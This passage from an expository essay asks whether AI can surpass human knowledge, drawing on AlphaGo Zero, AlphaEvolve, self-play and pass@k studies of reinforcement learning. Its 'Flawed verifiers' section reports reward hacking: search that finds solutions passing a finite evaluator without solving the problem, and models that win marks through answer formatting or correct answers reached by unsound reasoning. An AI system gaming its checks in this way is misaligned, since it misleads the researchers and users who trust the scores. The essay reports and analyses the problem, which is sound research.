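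To test all three, they built a fictional world by replacing the names in a network of real facts about people, countries and occupations with invented ones, so that no model could have already been trained on the facts. Simulated experts, each right about some facts and wrong about others, then wrote paragraphs for language models to learn from.

For denoising, they made each expert right about as few as 20% of the facts, with random errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. This is possible because about 20 experts agree on the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 scatter their mistakes over many wrong ones. The judges who were right 40% of the time had only two answers to choose from, so their mistakes all fell on the same wrong answer.

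In the test of selection, the experts were specialised. Each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but wrote more often about subjects they knew well. With enough experts, the model got almost everything right. It did worse when experts wrote more about subjects they knew little about.

Generalization was much harder. Suppose one expert knows that Ada's teacher was Bo, and another knows that Bo was born in Lund. Neither knows where Ada's teacher was born. This has the same structure as Swanson's inference, with Bo as the link instead of thin blood. The researchers trained a larger model, with about a billion adjustable numbers, on the experts' paragraphs and on 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert could have known. It learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the questions that needed facts from two experts, compared with 20% for guessing from which names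 often appear together. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in varied ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step ("Ada's teacher was Bo") before answering raised it to over 60%.

A model can therefore know both facts it needs for an answer and fail to combine them, even when someone asks the right question. Writing out the steps helps by turning one hard question into two easy ones, and today's reasoning models do this routinely. Swanson's problem was harder in another way, because nobody had asked him about fish oil. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether AI can go beyond human knowledge.

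### Predicting what people could not

The record also contains things people wrote down without understanding. Finzi and colleagues argued that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this idea to natural science in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent years in the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws of their motion, which Johannes Kepler later worked out with the help of Brahe's data.

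Suppose we trained an AI only on texts written by 1601 and scored it on how well it predicted the next position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Brahe only had to write down what he saw, but the AI would have to predict when Mars would seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the network made those predictions more accurate, and nothing in this process would limit the AI to Brahe's level of understanding. The same could be true of any table of measurements that nobody has explained.

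Good predictions don't always require the right theory, which weakens the argument. Ptolemy's system, in which the planets moved on circles attached to other circles, predicted their positions fairly well for about 1,400 years. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. They claim only that nothing in principle prevents a model from surpassing the people it learned to predict. That seems right, but it leaves open how much data and computing a model would need to get from Brahe's journal to Kepler's laws.

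### Patel's challenge

If the record holds many unseen connections, a model that has absorbed most of it should be finding them. In August 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why this hadn't happened. Patel said that language models had memorised almost all human knowledge but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure, which is Swanson's method, though he probably didn't have Swanson in mind.

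Amodei answered that the models weren't yet skilled enough. He said they already showed ordinary creativity, such as writing a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, but a discovery might need both wide knowledge and great skill. He expected biology to suit them because it depends more than physics on knowing many facts, and he thought the models were close to connecting those facts. He admitted that he couldn't really explain why their advantage in knowledge hadn't already made up for their lack of skill.

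The economist Tyler Cowen replied in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". He was less sure in *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution.

*LLM Daydreaming* (2025), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, took Cowen's point further. People in the shower find themselves thinking about things they haven't considered for years, whereas a language model does nothing until it gets a prompt. It also doesn't learn from its own thinking, because the numbers adjusted during training stay fixed afterward. Gwern compared it to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and knew of no such person who had produced a major new idea.

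Gwern proposed a "day-dreaming loop" to supply what was missing. A program picks two items at random from a store of knowledge and has a model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious. Another model judges whether the result is new, coherent and useful. Results that pass go back into the store, where they can be combined with other items later. Most pairs would produce nothing useful, and he guessed that this background thinking could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run. He thought few users would pay that for an occasional insight, which might explain why nobody had built it.

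Wren's network gives a rough idea of the scale of such a search. If a model could judge each of the network's 6.4 billion pairs for a tenth of a cent, judging them all would cost about $6.4 million, which a large AI company could afford. Finding out which connections are true may be a much bigger obstacle than thinking of them. If the model wrongly approved just one worthless pair in a thousand, it would produce more than six million false leads, and testing fish oil alone took 32 patients and 17 weeks.

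That may be why the clearest answers to Patel have come from mathematics, where proofs are easy to check. Since early 2025, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, AI systems have begun to do novel mathematical work, so it is no longer true that models have discovered nothing. The best-known case in medicine, the field Patel took his example from, is more disputed.

### The bacterial gene-transfer hypothesis

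José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies stretches of DNA that use viruses to spread between bacteria. His team wanted to know how one family of this DNA had got into so many bacterial species. DNA in this family makes its own protein shells to travel in but has to take tails from viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria it can infect. After years of work, the team had found that the shells can pick up tails from many different viruses, and so get into many different bacteria, but had not yet published the finding.

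In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025), Penadés and colleagues describe giving the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several copies of a language model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. After about two days it returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements widen their range by using tails from different viruses, which is what the team had found.

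*New Scientist* then reported that much of this had already been published. In 2023 the same team had published a paper whose title said that the elements steal tails from viruses to spread, and the co-scientist had been given that paper. At the time, the researchers believed that an element could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later learned that shells could also join with tails outside the cell. The system may have got the right answer partly by overlooking that restriction, which had held the researchers back. Penadés agreed that all the pieces were already published, and said that the system had put them together.

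Kostoff made almost the same complaint about fish oil, and it applies to any discovery made by recombination. When the published pieces are closer to the conclusion, there is more reason to believe it but less left to discover. Still, Penadés's team had written the 2023 paper themselves and had needed experiments to go beyond its findings. A tool that suggested the right experiment at the start could have saved them a lot of time, even if every part of the suggestion came from their own work.

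The case is weaker as an answer to Patel, because the co-scientist did not have to notice anything unprompted. Experts had chosen a question they knew was worth asking and supplied a paper that contained most of the answer. They could recognise the right hypothesis among the five because they had already done the laboratory work. A team without those results would have had five plausible ideas and no way to tell from the record alone which was true.

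## The view that search and self-play exceed the record

The third answer concerns problems where software can check ideas without laboratory experiments. A machine can then produce many candidates and test them without human help. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8051 is easier than finding those factors from 8051 alone. A system that makes a thousand attempts and trains on the one that passed is learning from something better than its usual work. If it keeps doing this, its training data may eventually be better than any human example.

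### AlphaGo Zero

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. One of its neural networks had first learned to predict human experts' moves. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo made a play that, by its own estimate, a person would choose about once in 10,000 times. Commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

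People who think machines can surpass their examples often cite AlphaGo's move 37. A program that only imitated human players would almost never have played it. AlphaGo played it because it also looked ahead, using another network that had learned from self-play to predict who would win. In Sutton's terms, it had evaluation as well as variation. But one surprising move is weak evidence, and a sceptic could credit it partly to the human games AlphaGo had started from.

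Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). A single neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for every possible move, along with a number, v, that estimates who will win. The network's adjustable numbers start out random, so its outputs are useless at first.

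Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might go on. Every simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average estimate for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P is the probability the network first gave it, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. U is largest for moves with a high P and a low N. It shrinks each time a move is tried, so the simulations gradually shift towards moves with a high Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the search adds this estimate to the average for every move that led there.

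Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but A loses a group of stones six moves later. Once the program's simulations reach this loss, it tries B more often. By the end it might have tried B 1,200 times, A 300 times and all other moves 100 times. If it picks its move in proportion to these counts, B has a 75% chance of being played and A about 19%.

When the game ends, the rules of Go settle who won, which gives a result z of 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

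(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where p stands for the network's move probabilities and π for the improved ones from the search. (The full formula has another term that keeps the adjustable numbers small.) The squared part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting winners. The rest is the cross-entropy, the same measure that developers use in pretraining, with the search's choices in place of human text. So the network is still learning to imitate. But it imitates a version of itself that has had time to look ahead, and that version gets stronger whenever the network does.

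After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that program by 100 games to 0. A larger network that trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. Master, which used much the same method but also learned from human games, had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

Silver and his team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It remained better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. This comes close to a direct test of the ceiling argument for Go.

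The self-taught program also rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later tended to play variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board that people learn early.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from looking ahead during play. The full program scored 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, playing its most probable move without search, scored 3,055. This fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's continuum between remembering an answer and working it out, because training stores the results of earlier searches in the network, and each new search starts from there.

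Go suits this method in ways that most fields do not. Its rules are exact, so a program can work out what any move leads to without testing it in the physical world. Each trial takes very little time, whereas a person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. Every game has a clear winner. And because the program plays itself, its opponent is always about as good as it is, so each game gives it an example of a win to learn from, even when both sides are playing at random. Someone trying to prove an unproved theorem, by contrast, may fail every time and have no way to tell which attempt came closest. AlphaZero later applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Chess games often end in a draw, but the rules still determine the result of every game.

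### Open problems

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies a similar loop to problems that nobody has solved. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that the user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate solution. A language model receives some of the better programs and writes altered versions of them. The evaluator runs and scores these, and the best become the starting material for the next round. The language model does not change, so whatever the system has learned about the problem is in the programs it has kept.

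One of their examples is the problem of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a four-sided loop. The usual approach is to start with a random network and add or remove one line at a time. AlphaEvolve instead varies programs that build such networks, because elegant solutions often have short programs. In the mode the team used most, each program is itself a search method, with perhaps 100 seconds to find the best network it can. One slow, compute-heavy call to a language model can produce a program that searches millions of candidates with little compute.

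The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, tried 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result in 23, matched it in 36, and fell short in the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have got any one of these results with a few months' work, but the team got each in a day or two, often in fields outside their own.

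The 23 improvements show that search can go beyond the record, at least in the sense of producing a better answer than any in print, but they don't show how far beyond it can go. Georgiev and colleagues thought AlphaEvolve was best at results already within reach of current mathematics, where people had not spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They doubted that it was the right tool for problems that need deep new insight. Other AI systems have since proved much more famous conjectures by different methods.

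One AlphaEvolve experiment suggests that the record can also help a search by showing that a result is possible, even without showing how to reach it. The task was to build small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid. Mathematicians already knew how to build one that leaves out about q^(3/2) of the points in a grid of q². Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out about q log q points, which is far fewer when q is large. The team then told it that leaving out q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out roughly that many, and eventually matched the known result.

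On an open problem, nobody can honestly give that hint. Experts could still give other advice, and the system did much better for users who knew the subject than for users who didn't, so people deserve some of the credit for the 23 improvements. (Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that encouragement such as "You can do this" also seemed to help, and that the team doesn't know why.)

An evaluator can also test only a finite number of cases. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked on every grid size the team tried. A second Google system then wrote a proof that the construction always works, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a proof checker could confirm. The proof for similar sets in four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

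### Self-play for language models

AlphaEvolve needs a person to choose each problem and write its evaluator. In Go, self-play supplies endless new positions to practise on, and researchers have tried to give language models something similar. *SPADE* (2026), one of the newer attempts, traces the idea to TD-Gammon, a program from the 1990s that learned backgammon by playing itself. Language models have no opponent to beat, so in most of these systems one copy of the model sets problems and another solves them.

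*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used short computer programs as the problems. Suppose a program removes the duplicates from a list and adds up what remains. The model might have to predict the output for the list 2, 2, 5, which is 7, find any list that gives 7, or write the program given only some of its inputs and outputs. The computer can check each answer by running code, so nobody has to provide a solution.

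The same model also invents the tasks, and training rewards it for choosing a useful level of difficulty. The solver tries each task several times, with an average success rate r. The reward for proposing the task is

1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

A task the solver gets right once in eight tries earns 0.875, and one it gets right seven times in eight earns 0.125. Tasks it always or never solves earn nothing, because the solver would learn nothing from them. As the solver improves, old tasks become too easy and the proposer has to find harder ones.

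This training raised the average mathematics scores of two seven-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although all the tasks involved code. On a combined score for mathematics and coding, the better of the two trained models beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more. Three sizes of a coding model, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively.

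The name *Absolute Zero* is misleading, though. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but these models had already been pretrained on human text and code. The "zero" means only that the final stage of training used no human-written tasks. The benchmarks also consisted of problems with known answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can set its own exercises, but falls far short of showing that it can go beyond what humans know.

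Later systems change where tasks come from and how answers are checked. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026) criticises *Absolute Zero* and similar systems for leaving the range of tasks they cover unclear. Its system, EvoTD, arranges tasks by the skills they require and by their complexity, and creates new ones by varying both.

Checking answers is the harder part outside code. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a system called Agent0 that treats a model's most common answer to a question as correct. As with the 101 judges, this helps when the model is usually right and makes things worse when most of its answers share a mistake. Another system, SPICE, takes its questions and reference answers from documents, which makes its checks more reliable but means it depends on the human record again.

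### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Many researchers have now tested the claim, made in Sutton's defence, that reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model could already do. Most of them use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and its score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems. (In practice researchers don't know p and estimate it from a few hundred tries.) Take a benchmark with just two problems:

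| | Easy problem, one try | Hard problem, one try | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 58% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the score on a single try, which is what most users would notice. But the trained model can no longer solve the hard problem, and the base model scores higher when both get seven or more tries.

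Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on *Absolute Zero*, reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, on problems in mathematics, coding and reading diagrams. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 tries. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its one-try score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its score at 256 tries kept falling.

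With so many tries, a model might hit the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for some of the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions. It also gave a high probability to solutions written by the trained model, though they checked this on only two competition problems. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions stayed ahead of its base at every k. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, makes a model better at finding solutions already within its range.

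Whether a problem is within a base model's range depends on how many tries the model gets. A language model assigns some probability to almost every possible text, so it could solve almost any problem with enough tries. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing could do this. Their claim is about what a base model can solve in a realistic number of tries, up to about a thousand. They left open whether much longer training would change the result.

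In 2025, ProRL, a project from the chip company Nvidia, tried longer training on a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the ProRL team argued that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles after prolonged training from the same kind of starting model. Higher average scores don't settle whether that range has expanded, since Yue and colleagues had found those too.

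Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested ProRL's model and found a flaw in many of these comparisons. Researchers usually cap the length of an answer and count unfinished ones as wrong, but base models tend to give long answers. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, ProRL's base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers and ProRL in only 2%, so part of ProRL's apparent lead came from the cap. Of nine published models that Yang tested under the usual caps, only one fell behind its base at large k by more than chance would likely explain, and that result was borderline.

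Yang then raised the cap to about 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. ProRL beat its base by 11 percentage points at one try but trailed it by two points at 128 tries. Another model of the same size had similar results, while two models with seven billion parameters showed no reliable loss. ProRL's claim therefore did not hold for competition mathematics when models had many tries, although the shortfall was small. The test did not include the logic puzzles where prolonged training had helped most.

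The averages hide large changes in both directions. The base model solved two of the problems 14 times each in 128 tries. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Yang found that training improved results on hard problems on average. The losses at large k came from the 2% to 3% of solvable problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

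Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved, so the total fell. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model makes real gains. The result is weaker evidence that the base model couldn't solve the newly solved problems at all, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

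They attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 tries, so more training on it can't raise pass@256 but can make the answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues concentrated training on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the score at 256 tries on a 2025 competition rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On their other three benchmarks, the score ended within half a percentage point of the base model's.

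With most training methods, a model learns nothing from those problems. These methods compare each attempt with the average of its group, and if all eight fail, every attempt is average. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries will give eight failures 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues avoided this by penalising every wrong answer, which pushes the model away from mistakes it keeps making. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead had a teacher model write solutions to a few problems at the edge of a model's ability before reinforcement learning began. The average score at 256 tries rose by 9.8 points over the base models. But the teacher's solutions were outside help, so the experiment can't show what reinforcement learning does alone.

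A more informative verifier can also help. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied programming tasks that its starting model never solved. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, then it suddenly found the key idea and went on to solve nearly all the tasks. This is some of the best evidence against the strict version of Yue and colleagues' view, although the tasks came from narrow families, where one key idea can solve many tasks.

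Other experiments test how models combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained by reinforcement learning could solve longer puzzles than those in training, using arrangements of steps they had not seen before. *Select and Improve* (2026) found such gains only when a model had already seen a few examples of combining skills. Without them, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the model had each skill separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

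Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues suspected that training in which a model acts, sees what happens and acts again might give different results. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this on tasks that included repairing code and using a computer's command line. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of tries grew. In these tasks a model receives new information as it works, so it can learn from more than a single score at the end.

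The change inside a model can be surprisingly small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write solutions to competition problems and replaced its next token only where a trained model would have chosen a different one. This affected about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training. Just making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. This fits the view that the ability was mostly there already, but a few choices can decide a long piece of work, as they do in Go, and the base model didn't make the right ones on its own.

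Current evidence suggests that short training runs on single-answer problems mostly make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Training can go further when the verifier gives partial credit, when practice concentrates on failures, or when the model can act and observe the results. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The largest commercial models are much bigger and get far more reinforcement learning, and outsiders can rarely compare them with their base models.

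Even if Yue and colleagues were right, their result would not show that models are limited to what humans have already recorded. They compare a trained model with its base model, and a base model's thousandth try may be something no person has written. AlphaEvolve improved on published results using a language model that was not trained further during the search. When a checker can pick out one success from thousands of failures, pass@k at large k matters more than the score at one try. Training that makes a model reliable by removing its rare, odd answers may therefore make it a better assistant but less able to discover new things.

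### Flawed verifiers

A system trained against a verifier gets better at passing the verifier, which may differ from doing what its designers wanted. Georgiev and colleagues encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems required a function that never drops below zero. A computer can't test every point, so an evaluator might test only a thousand. A search that tries enough candidates may then find a function that is positive at all thousand points but negative somewhere between them, and that function could beat the best known result without solving the problem. The team also found that the choice of evaluator strongly affected how good the valid results were. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, scoring the distances between them worked better than counting how many touched, because it gave credit for near misses.

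Milder versions affect ordinary training. Software that marks mathematics usually looks for a final answer in a box, so a model can gain points by learning to put its answer in one. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement from short training runs to this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise found that formatting improved first and reasoning more slowly. The same software gives full marks for a right answer with bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest competition problems. They found no sound working for one of the six problems they judged for the base model, or for two of the six that the trained model had answered correctly.

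A proof checker closes almost all of these gaps because it examines every step, but it can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving or whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A program's tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Many questions have no verifier that runs on a computer; for example, nobody has a simulation of the human body good enough to replace the fish-oil trial.

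## The view that new knowledge must come from the world

The fourth answer is that new knowledge about nature has to come from contact with the world, because reading and thinking can't settle a question that nothing in the record bears on. The data processing inequality supports at least this limit on reading and thinking. Doctors, for example, found out whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's by giving it to some of them.

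A measurement can add a lot of information. In Dendral's problem, nuclear magnetic resonance data narrowed the million or so remaining structures to one. If every candidate was equally likely, the data provided as much information as about 20 yes-or-no answers, since each answer at best halves the number of candidates. All the earlier rules and data together had provided as much as about five such answers.

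People who hold this view disagree about whether a machine would need feedback on its own actions, an ability to imagine physical situations, or a place in a community of scientists to discover new things.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), predict that AI will soon learn mostly from data it generates by acting. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. They add that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs can't be in that data, because they lie beyond what people now understand. That last claim is too strong, since Le Verrier used old observations of Uranus to find Neptune.

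People who hold this view also don't expect much from synthetic data made by a fixed procedure, because a learner that keeps improving will soon have nothing more to learn from it. The data has to get harder as the learner gets better, as it does in self-play. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this approach to the physical world, with systems that would differ from a chatbot in four ways. First, the system's experience would run in one long stream, whereas a chatbot typically carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next. An experiential system could follow someone's sleep and diet for months, or work on a new material for years, and accept a bad result now for a better one later.

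It would also do more than converse. It might run code, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory, and then observe what happened.

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, an AI's rewards would come from the effects of its actions. At present, a human expert often scores a model's answer before anybody has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and think it limits how good a system can get, because the system can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. For example, someone who only reads a strange cake recipe might give it a low mark even if it works. Someone who eats the cake can report that it's good, which gives the system a reason to keep the recipe.

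Finally, the system would not have to think in human terms. It might find more efficient ways to reason than human language, and it could learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. Silver and Sutton point out that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by making hypotheses and testing them. An AI that can't do the same, they write, will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

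AlphaProof is an odd example for this view because all its feedback came from software and it never observed anything outside a computer. It supports the third answer better than the fourth. The experiments in which language models repaired code and saw the results have the same limitation.

Physical experiments are much slower and can do damage. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel discussion at which two particle physicists raised this objection with Silver. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad works at the Large Hadron Collider, where a person adjusts the magnets that keep the protons on course. A machine could in principle learn to do this by trial and error, but one bad error would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, but that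 even harmless experiments on a real system take time and money. Silver agreed that reinforcement learning suits areas where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them to avoid large ones.

If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had taken 17 weeks, as the fish-oil trial did, playing them one after another would have taken 1.6 million years. Running that many trials at once would require about 157 million patients. A system that already knows a lot of medicine should need far fewer trials than one that starts at random, which is a good reason to keep using the human record.

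Simulators are one way to avoid the problem, and Silver and Sutton suggest using one to estimate the strength of new materials. A simulator can reveal consequences of known physics that nobody has worked out, just as the rules of Go contain strategies that nobody has played, although it can't show that the physics it uses is wrong.

Choosing the reward is also difficult. Silver and Sutton list dozens of quantities that a system could try to improve, including profit, exam results and heart rate. But a health assistant rewarded for lowering its user's resting heart rate might recommend a drug that slows the heart. Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network combine several signals into one reward and adjust the mixture when the user is dissatisfied. The user then acts as the verifier and has the advantage over today's raters of having lived with the results, though he may not notice harm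 that takes ten years to appear.

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a system that learns from its own experience without relying on human data. This goes further than the paper's approach, in which a small amount of human data guides a large amount of independent learning. It would also make new discoveries in physical science harder, because the system would need more trials to make up for the missing knowledge.

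### Grounded imagination

Einstein's general theory of relativity is hard to explain if new ideas come from new data, because he had very little. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a language model could not have invented the theory because it lacks one of three kinds of inference.

The study of the planets provides examples of deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result, as when an astronomer uses Newton's law of gravity and the positions of the planets to predict where Uranus will be. If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Induction goes from many cases and results to a rule, as when Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in Brahe's records. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes something that would explain it, as when Le Verrier proposed an unseen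 planet because Uranus had strayed from its predicted path.

Abduction can fail. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Le Verrier blamed this on another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist. This time the rule was wrong, and explaining Mercury's motion took a new theory of gravity. Zahavy counts inventing a new rule as abduction too.

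Zahavy stresses that the data did little to prompt a new theory. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and it was just 43 arcseconds a century. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the error was about one part in 12.5 million of the angle it covered. A system trained to predict the planets' motions would have had almost no error left to reduce. If it had tried to remove that last error, he thinks it would probably have added something like Vulcan to the old theory.

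In 1907 Einstein realized that a man falling from a roof would feel no gravity while he fell. A physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see objects he dropped together hit the floor at the same time, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which he called the equivalence principle. Zahavy believes that Einstein reached it by simulating the physical experience in his mind, and quotes his remark that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking.

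Turning this idea into a theory took eight more years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but rejected them because they mistakenly thought that they did not agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein corrected the error in 1915 and arrived at

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes how space and time curve, and the right side describes the matter and energy present, multiplied by a constant, κ.

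Zahavy accepts that machines could do most of this later work. He writes that a language model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and could find mistakes like the one in 1913 by systematically trying the assumptions in different combinations. It might even detect that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism. But he holds that language models are "structurally incapable" of producing those assumptions.

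The history of relativity doesn't show this. Language models already perform abduction in the ordinary sense when they trace a program's failure to its cause or work out who committed a fictional murder. Zahavy himself says that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by François Chollet, requires an abductive leap, because the solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples. Language models now solve most of the puzzles in its original version. So the argument has to rest on the invention of new basic rules, which people also do much less often than ordinary abduction.

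Zahavy's point about the missing error signal concerns what a model would learn from planetary data. It doesn't limit what a trained model might propose if someone asked it to resolve the clash he thinks it could find. The equivalence principle fits in one sentence of ordinary words, and a language model gives every such sentence some probability. But the model might propose many worse ideas first, and someone would have to recognise the good one. Mercury's orbit offers at least a partial test, since Einstein showed on 18 November 1915 that his developing theory predicted it correctly. A machine could in principle run the same test on every theory it derived. Such a search might still take too long to be practical, but Zahavy doesn't estimate how long it would take.

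The record also held a better clue than Mercury. Newton's theory uses mass in two ways, as resistance to being pushed and as the strength of gravity's pull, but doesn't explain why the two are equal. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that they agreed to about one part in a billion. This equality caused no prediction errors, so training on predictions would not reveal it. But a reader looking for unexplained coincidences could have found it in print, and Einstein said that his idea gave it a deep physical meaning.

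Zahavy proposes a remedy: physically consistent world models in which an AI could carry out thought experiments. He contrasts programs that only generate video with Google DeepMind's Genie, which lets a user or an AI act within the generated scene. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, the AI would need to cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

The remedy would have given the wrong result for light. A beam crossing an accelerating box curves relative to the box, because the floor moves up while the light crosses. In a box at rest on a planet, a simulator using the accepted physics of 1907 would have shown the beam going straight, because physicists thought light was a wave that gravity did not affect. The two boxes would therefore have appeared different. Einstein assumed that they were alike, and so predicted that gravity bends light, which astronomers confirmed in 1919. His imagination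 was useful partly because he trusted this principle more than the physics that a simulator would have contained.

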